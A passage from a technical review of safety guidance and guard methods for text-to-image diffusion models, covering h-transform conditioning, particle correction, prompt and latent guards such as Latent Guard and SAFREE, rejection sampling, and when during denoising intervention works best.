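Guo and colleagues accept that cost and train on unmodified runs of the model. Their first loss records each noisy image Y_t along a run, together with the verdict on the finished image, and fits a function ℓ by minimising

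E ∫ (ℓ(t, Y_t) − verdict)² dt.

The model's own h minimises this loss. The loss is called the martingale loss because, along an unmodified run, h is a martingale, a random quantity with no upward or downward trend.

An accurate h can still have an inaccurate gradient, just as a slightly wrinkled surface can have the right height and the wrong slope everywhere. The second loss, the martingale-covariation loss, therefore trains another network on the gradient itself. If a step of duration δ adds noise of variance δ, then on average

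(change in h) × (change in pixel k) / δ ≈ slope of h along pixel k.

For the two-outcome pixel at a² = 0.5 and x = 0, a typical noise of 0.1 (δ = 0.01) changes h by about 0.045. Multiplying the noise by this change and dividing by δ gives 0.45, the slope of h. Dividing the slope by h = 0.80 gives 0.57, the value of ∇ log h in the table above.

Learning the gradient separately helped in the tests. For a two-dimensional Gaussian restricted to one corner, the Wasserstein distance to the correct distribution, which measures how far samples would have to move, fell from 0.345 with the first loss to 0.077 with the second. For a one-dimensional Gaussian restricted to its upper tail, the largest gap between the generated and correct cumulative distributions fell from 6.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Guo and colleagues call this a close match. The gap is small, but the accompanying statistical test overwhelmingly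 rejects equality in both cases.

They also applied the method to share prices, conditioning four stocks on a fall in Tesla of more than 5% over ten days. Among the model's own samples that met this condition, an equally weighted portfolio lost 2.21% on average over the last five days. The learned corrections were evidently much too weak. At guidance scale 1, where an exact h would reproduce this figure, the portfolio lost an average of 0.01% with the first loss function and 0.36% with the second. At the larger scales chosen for the main comparison, 5 and 2 respectively, it still lost only 1.34% and 1.13%.

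### From an error in h to a share of harmful images

Guo and colleagues describe hard conditioning as satisfying a constraint "with probability one". Their theorem proves this for the exact h and the corrected starting noise, but the guarantee does not hold for a learned h. In one of their examples, they generated waiting times from an exponential distribution with mean 1, on the condition that every time exceed 1. About 9% of the generated times were below 1, compared with 63% without conditioning. They present these violations as realistic variety that soft guidance preserves, but in a safety filter they would amount to a 9% failure rate.

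For a learned h, the guarantee is the total-variation bound given earlier. Exact conditioning gives unsafe images zero probability, so this bound also limits the share of unsafe output. A useful limit requires a very small error η in ∇ log h. If the score is perfect and the starting noise is correct, only the term η √(T/2) remains. At T = 4.6, where a² has fallen to 0.01, guaranteeing less than 1% unsafe output requires η to be below 0.007. This limit applies to the length of the whole error vector, which has thousands of elements for a real image.

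The bound also defines η as the largest error at any noisy image and any noise level. For the two-outcome pixel, η is infinite for any network with bounded output, because ∇ log h grows without limit on the unsafe side as the noise vanishes. Guo and colleagues note that the proof needs only the average squared error over conditioned runs. Their training instead controls this error averaged over unmodified runs, and they conjecture that the difference is unimportant if the network is flexible enough.

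Exact conditioning can increase the average squared error by at most a factor of 1/P(safe), because it raises the probability of every safe run by that factor. When 3.8% of outputs are safe, as on MMA-Diffusion, the factor is 26, so the root-mean-square error can be up to about five times larger than the error measured in training. A low P(safe) therefore weakens the bound through both the score error and h.

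The published theorem has a smaller flaw in that it omits the schedule's largest noise rate, which multiplies η in one of the lemmas behind it. The omission doesn't affect the bound for Lu's schedule, where this rate is 1, but it can make the printed bound too small for schedules that add noise much faster.

### Simulating ahead

Training can be avoided altogether if the sampler can afford to look ahead. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, start M trial runs from the current noisy image and check how each one ends. Let v_m be 1 if trial m ends well and 0 otherwise, and let G_m be the gradient, with respect to x, of the log-probability of that trial's first step. Their estimate is

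∇ log h(x) ≈ Σ v_m G_m / Σ v_m.

Because the steps are Gaussian, G_m depends on the random noise in the trial's first step. The formula in effect averages the first steps of the trials that ended in safe images and pushes the real run in the same direction. It doesn't need the detector's gradient, so a yes-or-no detector is enough, and the detector is applied to finished images instead of a blurry average.

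The estimate is least reliable where h is small. If 3.8% of endings are safe, there is a 54% chance that none of 16 trials succeeds, and the sampler then has no direction to follow. Zhu and colleagues set a minimum value for the denominator to keep the estimate stable, which also weakens the guidance when h is small. They attribute the difficulty to the original model, which rarely produces what the user wants.

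A predictor trained on the model's own runs has the same weakness, because few of those runs reach the desired outcome. *DOHF* (Guo, Sheng et al., 2026) measured this on a mixture of two Gaussians, one of which held about 1% of the samples. Guidance with a predictor learned from the frozen model raised that share from 1.12% to 14.88%, whereas exact conditioning would have raised it to 100%. The paper's own method repeatedly retrains the model and generates new runs from the retrained version. It reached 100% in a tenth as many updates. However, it changes the weights, which safety guidance is supposed to leave unchanged.

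Zhu and colleagues proved a total-variation bound for their estimate and tested the method on reinforcement-learning benchmarks. The martingale losses also have a bound, and their tests used Gaussians, share prices and hospital queues. STG and the method of Carvajal Reyes and colleagues were tested on harmful images, but neither has a bound on its distance from exact conditioning. On this evidence, the error bounds cannot support a claim about how often a protected image model produces nudity or violence.

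### Correcting the errors with several runs

Another approach accepts a poor estimate of h and corrects the result afterwards. It generates several images at once, called particles. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) describes three operations in each round: move the particles, weight each one to correct for how it moved, and draw a new set in proportion to the weights. The Feynman–Kac correctors mentioned earlier work this way, as do twisted diffusion samplers, which use an estimate ĥ of the h-function both to steer and to weight the particles.

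Let p(y | x) be the probability of a step under the original model and r(y | x) its probability under the guided sampler. A particle starts with weight ĥ(x), and each step from x to y multiplies the weight by

p(y | x) ĥ(y) / [ĥ(x) r(y | x)].

At the last step, the finished image's true safety label, 1 if safe and 0 if not, replaces ĥ(y). When we multiply all these factors together, every ĥ cancels, leaving the label times the ratio of the run's probability under the original model to its probability under the guided sampler. With enough particles, the weighted images therefore follow the exact conditional distribution even if ĥ is badly wrong, as long as the guided sampler can produce every safe run. The weights also correct the distribution of the starting noise. They require a stochastic sampler, since a deterministic step has no probability to compare.

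In the beach example, the original model yields 60 beach scenes, 30 portraits and 10 nudes, and a guided sampler yields 10 beach scenes and 90 portraits. If all runs of one kind have the same weight, each beach scene counts 60/10 = 6 and each portrait 30/90 = 1/3. The weighted totals are 60 and 30, which restores the two-to-one ratio. But by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², these 100 weighted images are equivalent to only about 22 independent ones.

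As a rule of thumb, the number of particles needed grows like the exponential of the KL divergence of the exactly conditioned runs from the guided ones. With no guidance, the divergence is −log P(safe), so the number is about 1/P(safe), the same as for rejection sampling. Guiding with a good estimate of h lowers this number, though a bad estimate can raise it. With too few particles, resampling fills the set with copies of a few runs, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a common failure of these methods.

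Even a small set of particles protects against the harms that the final check can detect. An image that fails the check gets weight zero, so the sampler returns an unsafe image only if the check misses it, and returns nothing if every particle fails. However, a small set cannot guarantee that safe images are sampled in the right proportions.

A simpler method related to particle correction keeps a single run and chooses each step from several candidates, with probability proportional to their estimated chance of a good outcome. With many candidates, this follows ĥ closely, but it doesn't correct errors in ĥ. Jaiswal and Farooque found that this selection worked well for molecules and MNIST digits. In the greyscale test on Stable Diffusion, it raised compliance only from 7.2% to 9.0% and took 16 times as much computation as their learned guidance.

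## Latent guards that block or rewrite a request

The final check that particle methods rely on can also protect a model that uses no guidance. The generator runs as usual, and a guard then accepts or blocks the result. Other guards act sooner, on the prompt or on a half-finished image. A latent guard checks or edits one of the model's internal representations, either the vectors that encode the prompt or the compressed image. A guard's effect on the distribution of images depends mainly on where it acts.

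### Blocking a prompt

The simplest prompt guard is a list of forbidden words, which misses synonyms. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the list but matches prompts to it by meaning instead of spelling.

A language model wrote the training prompts around 578 harmful concepts, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harm. For example, "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". These prompts and those for another 145 concepts, kept for testing, make up the CoPro dataset.

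The guard uses the image model's own text encoder without changing it. For each concept on the list, a small attention layer weights the prompt's tokens by their relevance to that concept, so that "murdered" gets a high weight and "man" a low one. The layer combines the weighted tokens into a single vector, and a second layer turns the concept into another vector. Training pulls the concept's vector towards the vector of the unsafe prompt written around it, and pushes it away from those of the safe rewrite and the other prompts in the batch. To check a new prompt, the guard measures the cosine distance between the two vectors for every concept and blocks the prompt if any distance falls below a threshold. An operator can add a concept without retraining. With 578 concepts, the check takes about a millisecond.

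These accuracies are for the 145 concepts that were not in the guard's training data. Half of the prompts in each test are safe, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Method | Concept named outright | Synonym | Adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Language model as judge | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Accuracy was lower on prompts from other sources. Latent Guard scored 79.4% on the Unsafe Diffusion dataset and 70.1% on I2P prompts mixed with harmless COCO captions, even though Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each. With only a random half of the concept list, the scores fell to 60.0% and 62.9%, so the guard still depends heavily on which concepts are listed.

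*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results for Latent Guard than the original tests did. On balanced sets of harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy averaged 59.3%. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts, it would have had to block 82% of the harmless ones. The choice of threshold can't fully explain the worse results, because a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold was also lower than in the original tests. People who try to evade a prompt filter can often do so.

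Both I2P tests count every I2P prompt as harmful, but in the Safe Latent Diffusion experiments, detectors flagged only 39% of the images that an unprotected model made from these prompts. A guard that blocked every I2P prompt would get a perfect score on the harmful half of the test, while also preventing the 61% of images that the detectors did not flag.

A prompt guard cannot avoid this kind of loss. It blocks some prompts and leaves the image distribution of the others unchanged, so it can eliminate harm only by blocking every prompt that carries any risk. If it accepts the prompt that yields 60 beach scenes, 30 portraits and 10 nudes, all 10 nudes get through, and if it blocks that prompt, the 90 safe images are lost as well.

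Liu and colleagues also measured harm in the generated images. On Unsafe Diffusion, detectors flagged 2.9% of the images with Latent Guard, compared with 13.8% when the language model did the filtering. But they replaced each blocked prompt with a blank image, which is never harmful, so a guard that blocks too much scores better on this measure.

### Rewriting a prompt

SAFREE, which several methods in the earlier sections build on, edits the prompt's embedding and lets generation go ahead. Yoon and colleagues start from a few phrases that describe the unwanted content, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". The embeddings of these phrases span an unsafe subspace C.

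To find the tokens responsible for harm, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time. Let p_i be the average of the prompt's token vectors without token i, and let P_C be the projection onto C. The distance from the unsafe subspace is then

d_i = |(I − P_C) p_i|,

where I is the identity. If leaving out a token moves the prompt unusually far from C, that token was holding it close. SAFREE marks the token when d_i is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens. This test is relative, so it can also mark a token in a harmless prompt.

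SAFREE replaces the vector p of each marked token with

P_in (I − P_C) p,

where P_in projects onto the span of the averages p_i. The first projection removes the unsafe component, and the second keeps the result within the range of embeddings that this prompt can produce. However, the second projection can bring back some of what the first removed. Suppose the unsafe direction is the first axis of a plane, the prompt's own span is the diagonal, and the token is (1, 1). Removing the unsafe component gives (0, 1), and projecting back onto the diagonal gives (0.5, 0.5). The token has shrunk by half but still points the same way.

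The edited prompt applies only to some of the denoising steps. Their number is 10 times the sigmoid of 1 − cos(original, projected), rounded, which lies between 5 and 9 whatever the prompt. During these steps, SAFREE also adjusts the network's internal features, a stage that Yoon and colleagues call re-attention. A Fourier transform separates broad structure from fine detail, and SAFREE shrinks any broad component that is larger under the edited prompt than under the original one. (The paper's text gives the comparison the other way round, but its equation and its stated purpose agree with this version.)

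The projection accounts for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, it lowered the attack success rate from 98.7% to 41.7% on P4D and from 95.7% to 59.7% on MMA-Diffusion. Adding the other two stages lowered these rates only slightly more, to 38.4% and 58.5%. Replacing the marked tokens with empty ones is a cruder edit, but it did better on MMA-Diffusion, at 51.2%. Yoon and colleagues still preferred the projection because it damaged harmless images less.

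SAFREE transfers well to other models because it needs only a text embedding. On P4D, it reduced attack success from 70.9% to 28.5% on SDXL and from 71.5% to 27.1% on Stable Diffusion 3. On ZeroScope, a text-to-video model, it reduced the share of unsafe outputs from 51.5% to 18.2% for sexual prompts but only from 71.7% to 50.6% for violent ones. Estimates of its benefit vary. For Ring-A-Bell on Stable Diffusion v1.4, Yoon and colleagues report an attack success rate of 11.4% against SAFREE, while the tests of the Safe Denoiser and of Safe Text Embedding Guidance gave 27.8% and 64%. These tests differed in their prompts, among other things.

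Kim and colleagues write SAFREE as ordinary guidance with a modified prompt c̃ in place of c, so it samples from the model under a different prompt rather than conditioning the original prompt on safety. If a prompt raises the pixel's chance of harm to 80% and the rewrite brings it back to 20%, one image in five is still harmful. The rewrite also doesn't necessarily preserve the relative probabilities of the safe images. Like Safe Text Embedding Guidance, though, SAFREE has the sampler use predictions that the model would make for some prompt.

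A test on artistic styles suggests how much SAFREE changes permitted images. When Yoon and colleagues used it to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised that style in 35% of the images prompted for it, down from 95%. For four other painters, whose styles should have stayed the same, recognition fell from 95% to 85%.

### Checking the image and drawing again

A guard on the finished image can block the 10 nudes and let the other 90 images through. If the sampler draws again after every block, this is rejection sampling, and its output follows the original model's distribution conditioned on the guard accepting the image. This holds however inaccurate the guard is, because its errors change which images it accepts, but the accepted images keep their relative probabilities.

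Suppose 10% of a prompt's images are unsafe, and the guard misses 5% of the unsafe images and blocks 2% of the safe ones. The share that passes is

0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.887,

and 0.005/0.887, or 0.56%, of the images that pass are unsafe. The cost is one over the pass rate, or 1.13 images generated for each one returned. The false alarms do little harm to the balance. Even if all of them fell on beach scenes, the ratio of beach scenes to portraits would only drop from 2 to 1.94.

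The same guard performs very differently on adversarial prompts. The second column below uses the 96.2% unsafe-image rate that Kim and colleagues measured on MMA-Diffusion.

| | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before the check | 10% | 96.2% |
| Pass the check | 88.7% | 8.5% |
| Images generated per image returned | 1.13 | 11.7 |
| Unsafe among returned images, with redrawing | 0.56% | 56% |
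| Requests that return an unsafe image, without redrawing | 0.5% | 4.8% |

On the adversarial prompt, redrawing gives the guard about a dozen chances to miss an unsafe image, and over half of the returned images are unsafe. If the system refuses after the first block, an unsafe image gets through on 4.8% of requests. Allowing up to three attempts raises this to 13%. An operator who redraws should therefore limit the number of attempts, although the conditioning is then no longer exact because some requests return nothing.

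Guo and colleagues consider rejection sampling impractical for users when acceptable results are rare, because the model must generate many images for each acceptable one. Combining guidance with a final check works well here. SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control left 16.7% of MMA-Diffusion images unsafe. If the guard in the example made errors at the same rates on those images, 82% would pass, of which 1.0% would be unsafe. The real unsafe share could be higher, because unsafe images that get past the guidance may be harder for the guard to judge. The check would also condition the guided model's distribution instead of the original model's.

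### Classifying compressed images

Decoding a compressed image for an ordinary detector often takes longer than the detection itself. In *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP*, Becker, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained a version of CLIP directly on 2.7 billion captioned compressed images. Like CLIP, it classifies an image by comparing it with descriptions in words. The larger of their two models correctly sorted 73.5% of photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, level with the best ordinary CLIP of similar size. On compressed images straight from a generator, the larger model scored 84.6% and the ordinary CLIP scored 85.1%.

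This suggests that a guard can skip the decoder without losing much accuracy, though recognising a teapot is easier than judging whether an image is acceptable. Becker and colleagues mention filtering as a use, but in their safety experiment they adjust the starting noise instead. They use SDXL-Turbo, which can generate an image in one step, and change the noise over 50 rounds so that the image looks less like a list of harmful concepts. The share of inappropriate images on I2P fell from 32% to 16%, compared with 13% for SLD. As with any sampler that adds no fresh noise, exact conditioning would discard the starting noise that leads to harmful images. Adjusting that noise until the image is safer doesn't preserve the proportions of the safe images.

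A new autoencoder requires a new Latent-CLIP. Training the larger model took 256 GPUs about four days.

### Stopping a run halfway

Some recent guards check the unfinished image and stop the run if it seems likely to produce a harmful image. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) converts the compressed image to a small picture with a linear map that can be fitted from only 100 examples. It then filters out the fine-grained noise and passes the result to a classifier. Each training picture carries the label of its run's finished image, so the classifier's score estimates the chance of harm, 1 − h, as with the learned harm predictors.

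The classifier's score is a slightly distorted estimate of h, the true chance of harm. The training sampler balances safe and unsafe examples, so if only 10% of a generator's images are unsafe, a score of 50% from a perfectly trained classifier would mean a true risk of 10%. Another loss term penalises scores that change during a run, even though the true chance of harm does change. A guard can still work with these scores if they rank runs correctly, because the operator can move the threshold, but guidance needs the gradient of log h itself.

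At step 20 of 50, the guard's accuracy was between 86% and 91% on the five generators used in training and between 74% and 89% on four others. On two of those four, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it missed about a third of the unsafe runs. Ordinary image classifiers did far worse at this step, but they had not been trained on such noisy images. It would be more useful to compare the guard with the same classifiers run on finished images.

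Even a perfect h-function makes an imperfect guard when the system applies a threshold to it midway. The two-outcome pixel has a 20% chance of ending at the unsafe value. If a guard knows the exact chance of harm at a² = 0.5 and stops every run above a fixed limit, the results are:

| Stop if the chance of harm exceeds | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs stopped | Unsafe share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
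| 50% | 38% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 28% | 2.7% |

Redrawing whenever the guard rejects a noisy image is again rejection sampling. It multiplies the probability of each finished image by the chance that a run ending there passes the guard. Some unsafe images still get through, and safe images whose runs looked risky become rarer. Guidance with the same h would bring every run to the safe value, because it redirects risky runs instead of rejecting them. A check on the finished image can catch unsafe images that the early guard missed, but it can't restore the safe images that the guard made rarer.

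Other detectors of this kind don't estimate h, even when they are accurate. In-Generation Detection, the method in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, classifies the network's noise prediction at step 5 of 50, with an average accuracy of 92.5%. Yang and colleagues trained it to separate I2P prompts from COCO captions, so every run from an I2P prompt counts as harmful, even if the final image is harmless. Accuracy on ordinary harmful prompts was 91.0% at step 5, 80.8% at step 15 and 90.3% at step 50. Because the image contains little evidence early in a run, the detector must be relying mainly on traces of the prompt in the noise prediction at that stage. It is therefore better understood as a prompt guard that detects harmful prompts through the image network. It may also have learned to distinguish the very different writing styles of I2P prompts and photo captions.

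*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small probe on the denoiser's guess at the finished compressed image, using a different kind of label: the score that ordinary safety checkers give the decoded guess. The probe therefore scores the average image instead of estimating h. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) saves more computation by reading features from inside the denoising network partway through an early step.

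### Checks in deployed systems

OpenAI checks both the requests to its image generator and the finished images. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026), the system refuses some requests before they reach the image model. The card for the preceding version, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, attributes this step to safety classifiers. A second model, trained to reason about a prompt's intent and the content policies, then checks all text and images that go into the generator, checks the output before the user sees it, and blocks anything that breaks the rules. OpenAI has since added a card for version 2.6 to its *Deployment safety* page.

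If such a system blocks an image without replacing it, it corresponds to the last row of the error-rate table, which is the safer choice against adversarial prompts. Checking the input as well means fewer high-risk prompts reach the final check.

Live video can't be checked in full before viewing, because the user sees each frame as the model produces it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how the video company Runway handles this case. Its system screens the input, sends frames to a fast classifier during the stream, and halts the stream if the classifier finds a problem. Runway aims to do this in under half a second, so a viewer may briefly see the offending frames. The system also checks the whole video before anyone can download or share it, since frames that look harmless separately may be unacceptable together.

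## At which denoising steps intervention works

Several of the methods above act during only part of a run, and which part differs between them. The Safe Denoiser corrects only the first steps. Research on negative prompts recommends waiting until the unwanted object has started to form. Dynamic Negative Guidance acts whenever its estimated chance of harm rises, which can happen at almost any step. Much, but not all, of this difference disappears once we put the results on a common scale.

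### The case for the first steps

Stable Diffusion numbers its noise levels from 1,000, at the start of generation, down to 0. The Safe Denoiser acts only between levels 1,000 and 780, the first 22% of the run, because Kim and colleagues found that it damaged the image later on. Kim, Kim and Park tested the timing directly, using Safety-Guided Flow with SAFREE on three sets of adversarial nudity prompts. They tried five windows under each of three rules:

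- Equal strength: every window opens at the first step and has the same strength per step, so a longer window adds more guidance in total.
- Equal budget: a longer window has a lower strength, so the total stays the same.
- Shifted window: a window of fixed length opens later and later.

Under all three rules, attack success was lowest when guidance covered only the first 20% or 40% of the run, and it rose as the window grew longer or moved later. Because this held under the equal-budget rule, timing matters apart from the amount of guidance. Under the equal-strength rule, a longer window contains all the guidance of a shorter one, so the rise suggests that late repulsion undoes some of the earlier protection rather than merely having no effect. Kim, Kim and Park do not establish how this happens. At late steps, guidance pushes away from the few nearest stored images, which may be a poor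 guide to what makes this particular picture unsafe.

Stopping guidance early also improved image quality. For prompts of the form "a photo of" an ImageNet class, with training photographs as the negation set, stopping after 22% of the run lowered FID from 36.81 to 31.81, compared with 29.77 for the unguided model. For sparse repellency at its weaker setting, stopping early lowered FID from 38.23 to 32.77. On the model that Kim, Kim and Park had fine-tuned to memorise its training images, it lowered FID from 43.07 to 32.44.

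Guidance in the late steps still reduced copying slightly on that last model. The 95th percentile of similarity to the training images was 0.317 with guidance throughout and 0.328 when guidance stopped early.

### The case for waiting

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied when a negative prompt takes effect in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 steps per image. They examined the network's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word of a prompt relates to each region of the image. When the ordinary prompt for a picture of a woman included "glasses", the maps linked the word to her face within the first four steps. When "glasses" was the negative prompt, this link appeared only at step eight. The network processes the two prompts separately, and their outputs are combined only in the subtraction, so the negative prompt has no face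 to act on until one has appeared in the image.

Ban and colleagues measured the delay by dividing the attention strength of the negative word by that of the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt. They averaged this ratio over ten random seeds for ten prompt pairs. For nouns it peaked at step 5, and for adjectives such as "rusty" it levelled off around step 10, once there was an object to describe.

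They then looked for the shortest run of consecutive steps that would remove an object. In one typical case, a negative prompt that began at step 1 had to stay on for about ten steps, but one that began at step 6 needed only about four. A negative prompt that began after step 11 didn't remove the object, presumably because the object already had its shape.

Starting a negative prompt too early can create the unwanted object. In one example, the model drew no glasses by default, but applying a negative prompt for glasses during only the first three steps made them appear in the final image. Ban and colleagues call this reverse activation. According to them, subtracting a glasses-like pattern from a blank region still leaves a glasses-like pattern, which the network then starts to complete. Keeping the negative prompt on cancels the object, but the object survives if the prompt stops after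 a few steps.

The first part of this explanation has some direct support. In five prompt pairs with ten seeds each, the negative prompt made the ordinary prediction move towards the unwanted object. The second part relies on a "momentum effect", for which the evidence is weaker. Consecutive noise predictions have a cosine similarity of up to 99.5%, but they would be similar in any run that takes small steps. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) deliberately uses both effects to steer pictures towards unfamiliar designs.

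Ban and colleagues chose steps 5 to 15 for negative prompting and compared this window with negative prompting at every step. They took 1,000 prompts from each of six caption datasets, with five seeds per prompt, and tried to remove objects that GPT-4V had detected in the original images. By GPT-4V's count, the window removed 54.2% of the objects and prompting at every step removed 63.5%. Human judges put the figures at 65.1% and 80.4%. The table's caption assigns the columns the other way round, but the reported ratios fit only this reading. GPT-4V rated the windowed image closer to the original in 83% of comparisons.

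The reason to wait is therefore to preserve the rest of the picture. An operator who cares only about removal would do better to apply the negative prompt from the start. The warm-up period in Safe Latent Diffusion involves the same trade-off.

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into individual features, and weakens the harmful ones. In a few case studies, intervening at even later steps made images safer and changed them more. However, images often became safer at later steps even without the intervention, so these cases are weak evidence about timing.

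### Early and late on one scale

Step 5 of 30 is 17% of the way through a run, inside the Safe Denoiser's window. Step 11, after which negative prompts fail, is 37% of the way through, near the end of the longer of the two best windows for Safety-Guided Flow. So what Ban and colleagues call the middle is early by the standards of the other papers, and both lines of research find little benefit from intervening in the second half of the run.

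A negative prompt has to stay on until about step 10, a third of the way through, whether it starts at step 1 or step 6, but Safety-Guided Flow can stop after a fifth of the steps. SAFREE may explain part of the remaining difference, because it ran together with Safety-Guided Flow and makes its own changes to the prompt. Negative prompting and Safety-Guided Flow also push the sample in different directions.

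The push away from stored unsafe images and the text direction from a negative prompt both stand in for the unsafe average D_unsafe, but their errors are smallest at different steps. Early in the run, the push away from the stored images hardly depends on the current image, so it is available from the first step, and it can work if the unsafe images share a broad layout. The text direction becomes useful later, because the negative prompt's prediction at first places an object somewhere in the middle of the frame regardless of the scene, and matches the object in this picture only in later steps.

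### The same correction in two units

The theory of exact conditioning seems to support intervening in the middle of the run. The h-function flattens as noise increases, and Jaiswal and Farooque measured a 492-fold fall in its variance on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they found that the average change in the noise prediction due to guidance peaked near level 500 for the red-pixel constraint and near level 700 for brightness, and was about a quarter as large at the first step.

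Part of this discrepancy arises because the CIFAR-10 model and Stable Diffusion add noise on different schedules, so the same level number corresponds to different amounts of noise. At the CIFAR-10 model's level 700, a² is about 0.007, which Stable Diffusion reaches at level 966. At its level 500, a² is about 0.08, which Stable Diffusion reaches at about level 710. On Stable Diffusion's scale, both peaks would fall in the first 30% of the run. This conversion is rough because image size and content also matter.

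The difference in units accounts for more of it. The Safe Denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow change the denoiser's output, whereas Jaiswal and Farooque change the noise prediction, which is a multiple of the score. The factor a/s² that converts a denoiser correction into a score correction grows from about 0.1 at a² = 0.01 to 9.5 at a² = 0.9. The table below shows the effect for the two-outcome pixel, which has a 20% chance of harm. The two correction columns are averages over exactly guided runs.

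| Noise level a² | Outcome explained by x | Correction to the denoiser | Correction to the score | Harmful runs if guidance stops here | Average effort if guidance starts here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (early) | 0.6% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 19.9% | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.37 | 0.13 | 18.6% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 (midway) | 49% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 10.2% | 0.39 |
| 0.9 (late) | 99% | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 3.3 |

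The second column gives the share of the outcome's variance that the noisy pixel accounts for. The last column gives the minimum effort, in nats, needed to bring every run to the safe value when guidance begins only at that level.

Both columns describe the exact correction for the same sampler, but in different units. In denoiser units, the correction is strongest at the first step and fades to almost nothing, which is the schedule Kim, Kim and Park recommend. In score units, it starts weak, peaks midway and fades again, which is the pattern Jaiswal and Farooque measured.

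Koulischer and colleagues give another reason for weak early guidance. At the start of denoising, the estimated chance of harm equals the prior, which they expect to be low. A low prior is reasonable when the prompt asks for an English breakfast and guidance is used to keep out the egg, but not when the prompt is adversarial. On MMA-Diffusion, where nearly all images generated without protection are unsafe, exact guidance would move the denoiser 96% of the way from the unsafe average to the safe one at the very first step.

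### Large content settles first

However, the table does not support stopping guidance early. If exact guidance of the pixel stops at a² = 0.1, 18.6% of runs still end in harm, barely fewer than without guidance. Safety-Guided Flow stops at a similar noise level or earlier and works well on nudity, so the one-pixel example must leave something out.

Image size also affects when the outcome settles. Suppose an image has n pixels that all equal −1 if it is unsafe and +1 if it is safe. Each noisy pixel adds its own evidence, so the noise level affects the chance of harm only through n a²/s², where a²/s² is the signal-to-noise ratio of each pixel. With 100 pixels, the outcome settles when a²/s² is 100 times smaller than with one pixel.

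The Safe Denoiser stops at level 780, where a² is only about 0.044 on Stable Diffusion's schedule. Exact guidance from pure noise to that point leaves 19.4% of runs harmful when the harmful content covers one pixel, 14.6% when it covers ten and 1.1% when it covers a hundred. Guiding only the early steps can therefore be enough for content that fills much of the picture, but can fail for a small detail.

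Several of the findings fit this account, even though real images are not rows of identical pixels. Nudity usually affects the whole figure, and the early windows work for it. Glasses are small, and removing them takes until a third of the way through the run. Copying depends partly on fine detail, and guidance in the late steps still helped there. The window tests for attack success all used nudity, so we can't conclude from them whether small harmful details, such as a hateful symbol on a shirt, need a later window.

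The same idea appears in physics as symmetry breaking, in which a system with more than one possible outcome commits to one within a short period. Koulischer and colleagues cite several studies that find such periods in diffusion models, including one by Giulio Biroli and colleagues, and describe them as "generative decisions". They argue that guidance should ideally act only during these periods, because at other times it reduces diversity without improving control. In 2024, Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that ordinary prompt guidance gives better images when limited to an interval of noise levels.

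Different features of an image settle at different times, so the best window for intervention may differ between kinds of harm. In experiments with Stable Diffusion 2, Koulischer and colleagues found that the step at which the guidance weight peaked varied with the prompt and from run to run. The earlier the guidance became active, the more the image changed.

*Spectral Guidance for Flexible and Efficient Control of Diffusion Models* (Moreira, Marques and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by finding, for each noise level, the features of the finished image that can best be recovered from the noisy one. It ranks them by squared singular value, which is the share of a feature's variance that can be recovered from the noisy image. At high noise, these values shrink towards zero for every feature except the constant one, which carries no information. Jaiswal and Farooque show that the variance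 of h is a weighted sum of the squared singular values, with weights that depend on how closely the safety condition matches each feature. The pixel's only non-constant feature is its outcome, and the second column of the table gives that feature's squared singular value.

Moreira and colleagues learn the leading features with a small network and steer along them. On CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy by 37 percentage points over the best training-free method. They report a phase transition in these values that coincides with the best period for guidance. This suggests that an operator could find a window by measuring instead of trying many, though their experiments concern labels, text descriptions and masks, not harmful content.

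### Leverage and information

The pixel only partly supports the claim that early steps have the most leverage over the outcome and the least information about it. Waiting does increase the average effort, from 0.22 nats at the start to 3.3 at a² = 0.9, where some runs have almost reached the unsafe value. But a single small nudge does little early on. At x = 0, moving the pixel slightly changes its chance of ending safe at a rate of 0.03 per unit when a² = 0.01, and 0.45 per unit when a² = 0.5. If the noisy image carries almost no information about the ending, a small change to it has almost no influence on the ending.

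Guidance that starts early can shape the image steadily over many steps, before there is any unsafe content to remove. It needs a direction that doesn't come from the noisy image, which a prompt or a set of stored examples can provide.

Detectors that judge the image itself have to run late in denoising. *TIDIER* (2026), a system for finding and repairing hateful images, checks the image at step 46 of 50, because harmful and safe prompts are hard to tell apart much earlier. If it finds harm, it returns to step 18 and generates the rest again. Rewinding alone lowered the average harm score from 0.86 to 0.62. Adding neutral content in the regions that the detected concept occupied, and repeating the correction, lowered it to 0.24.

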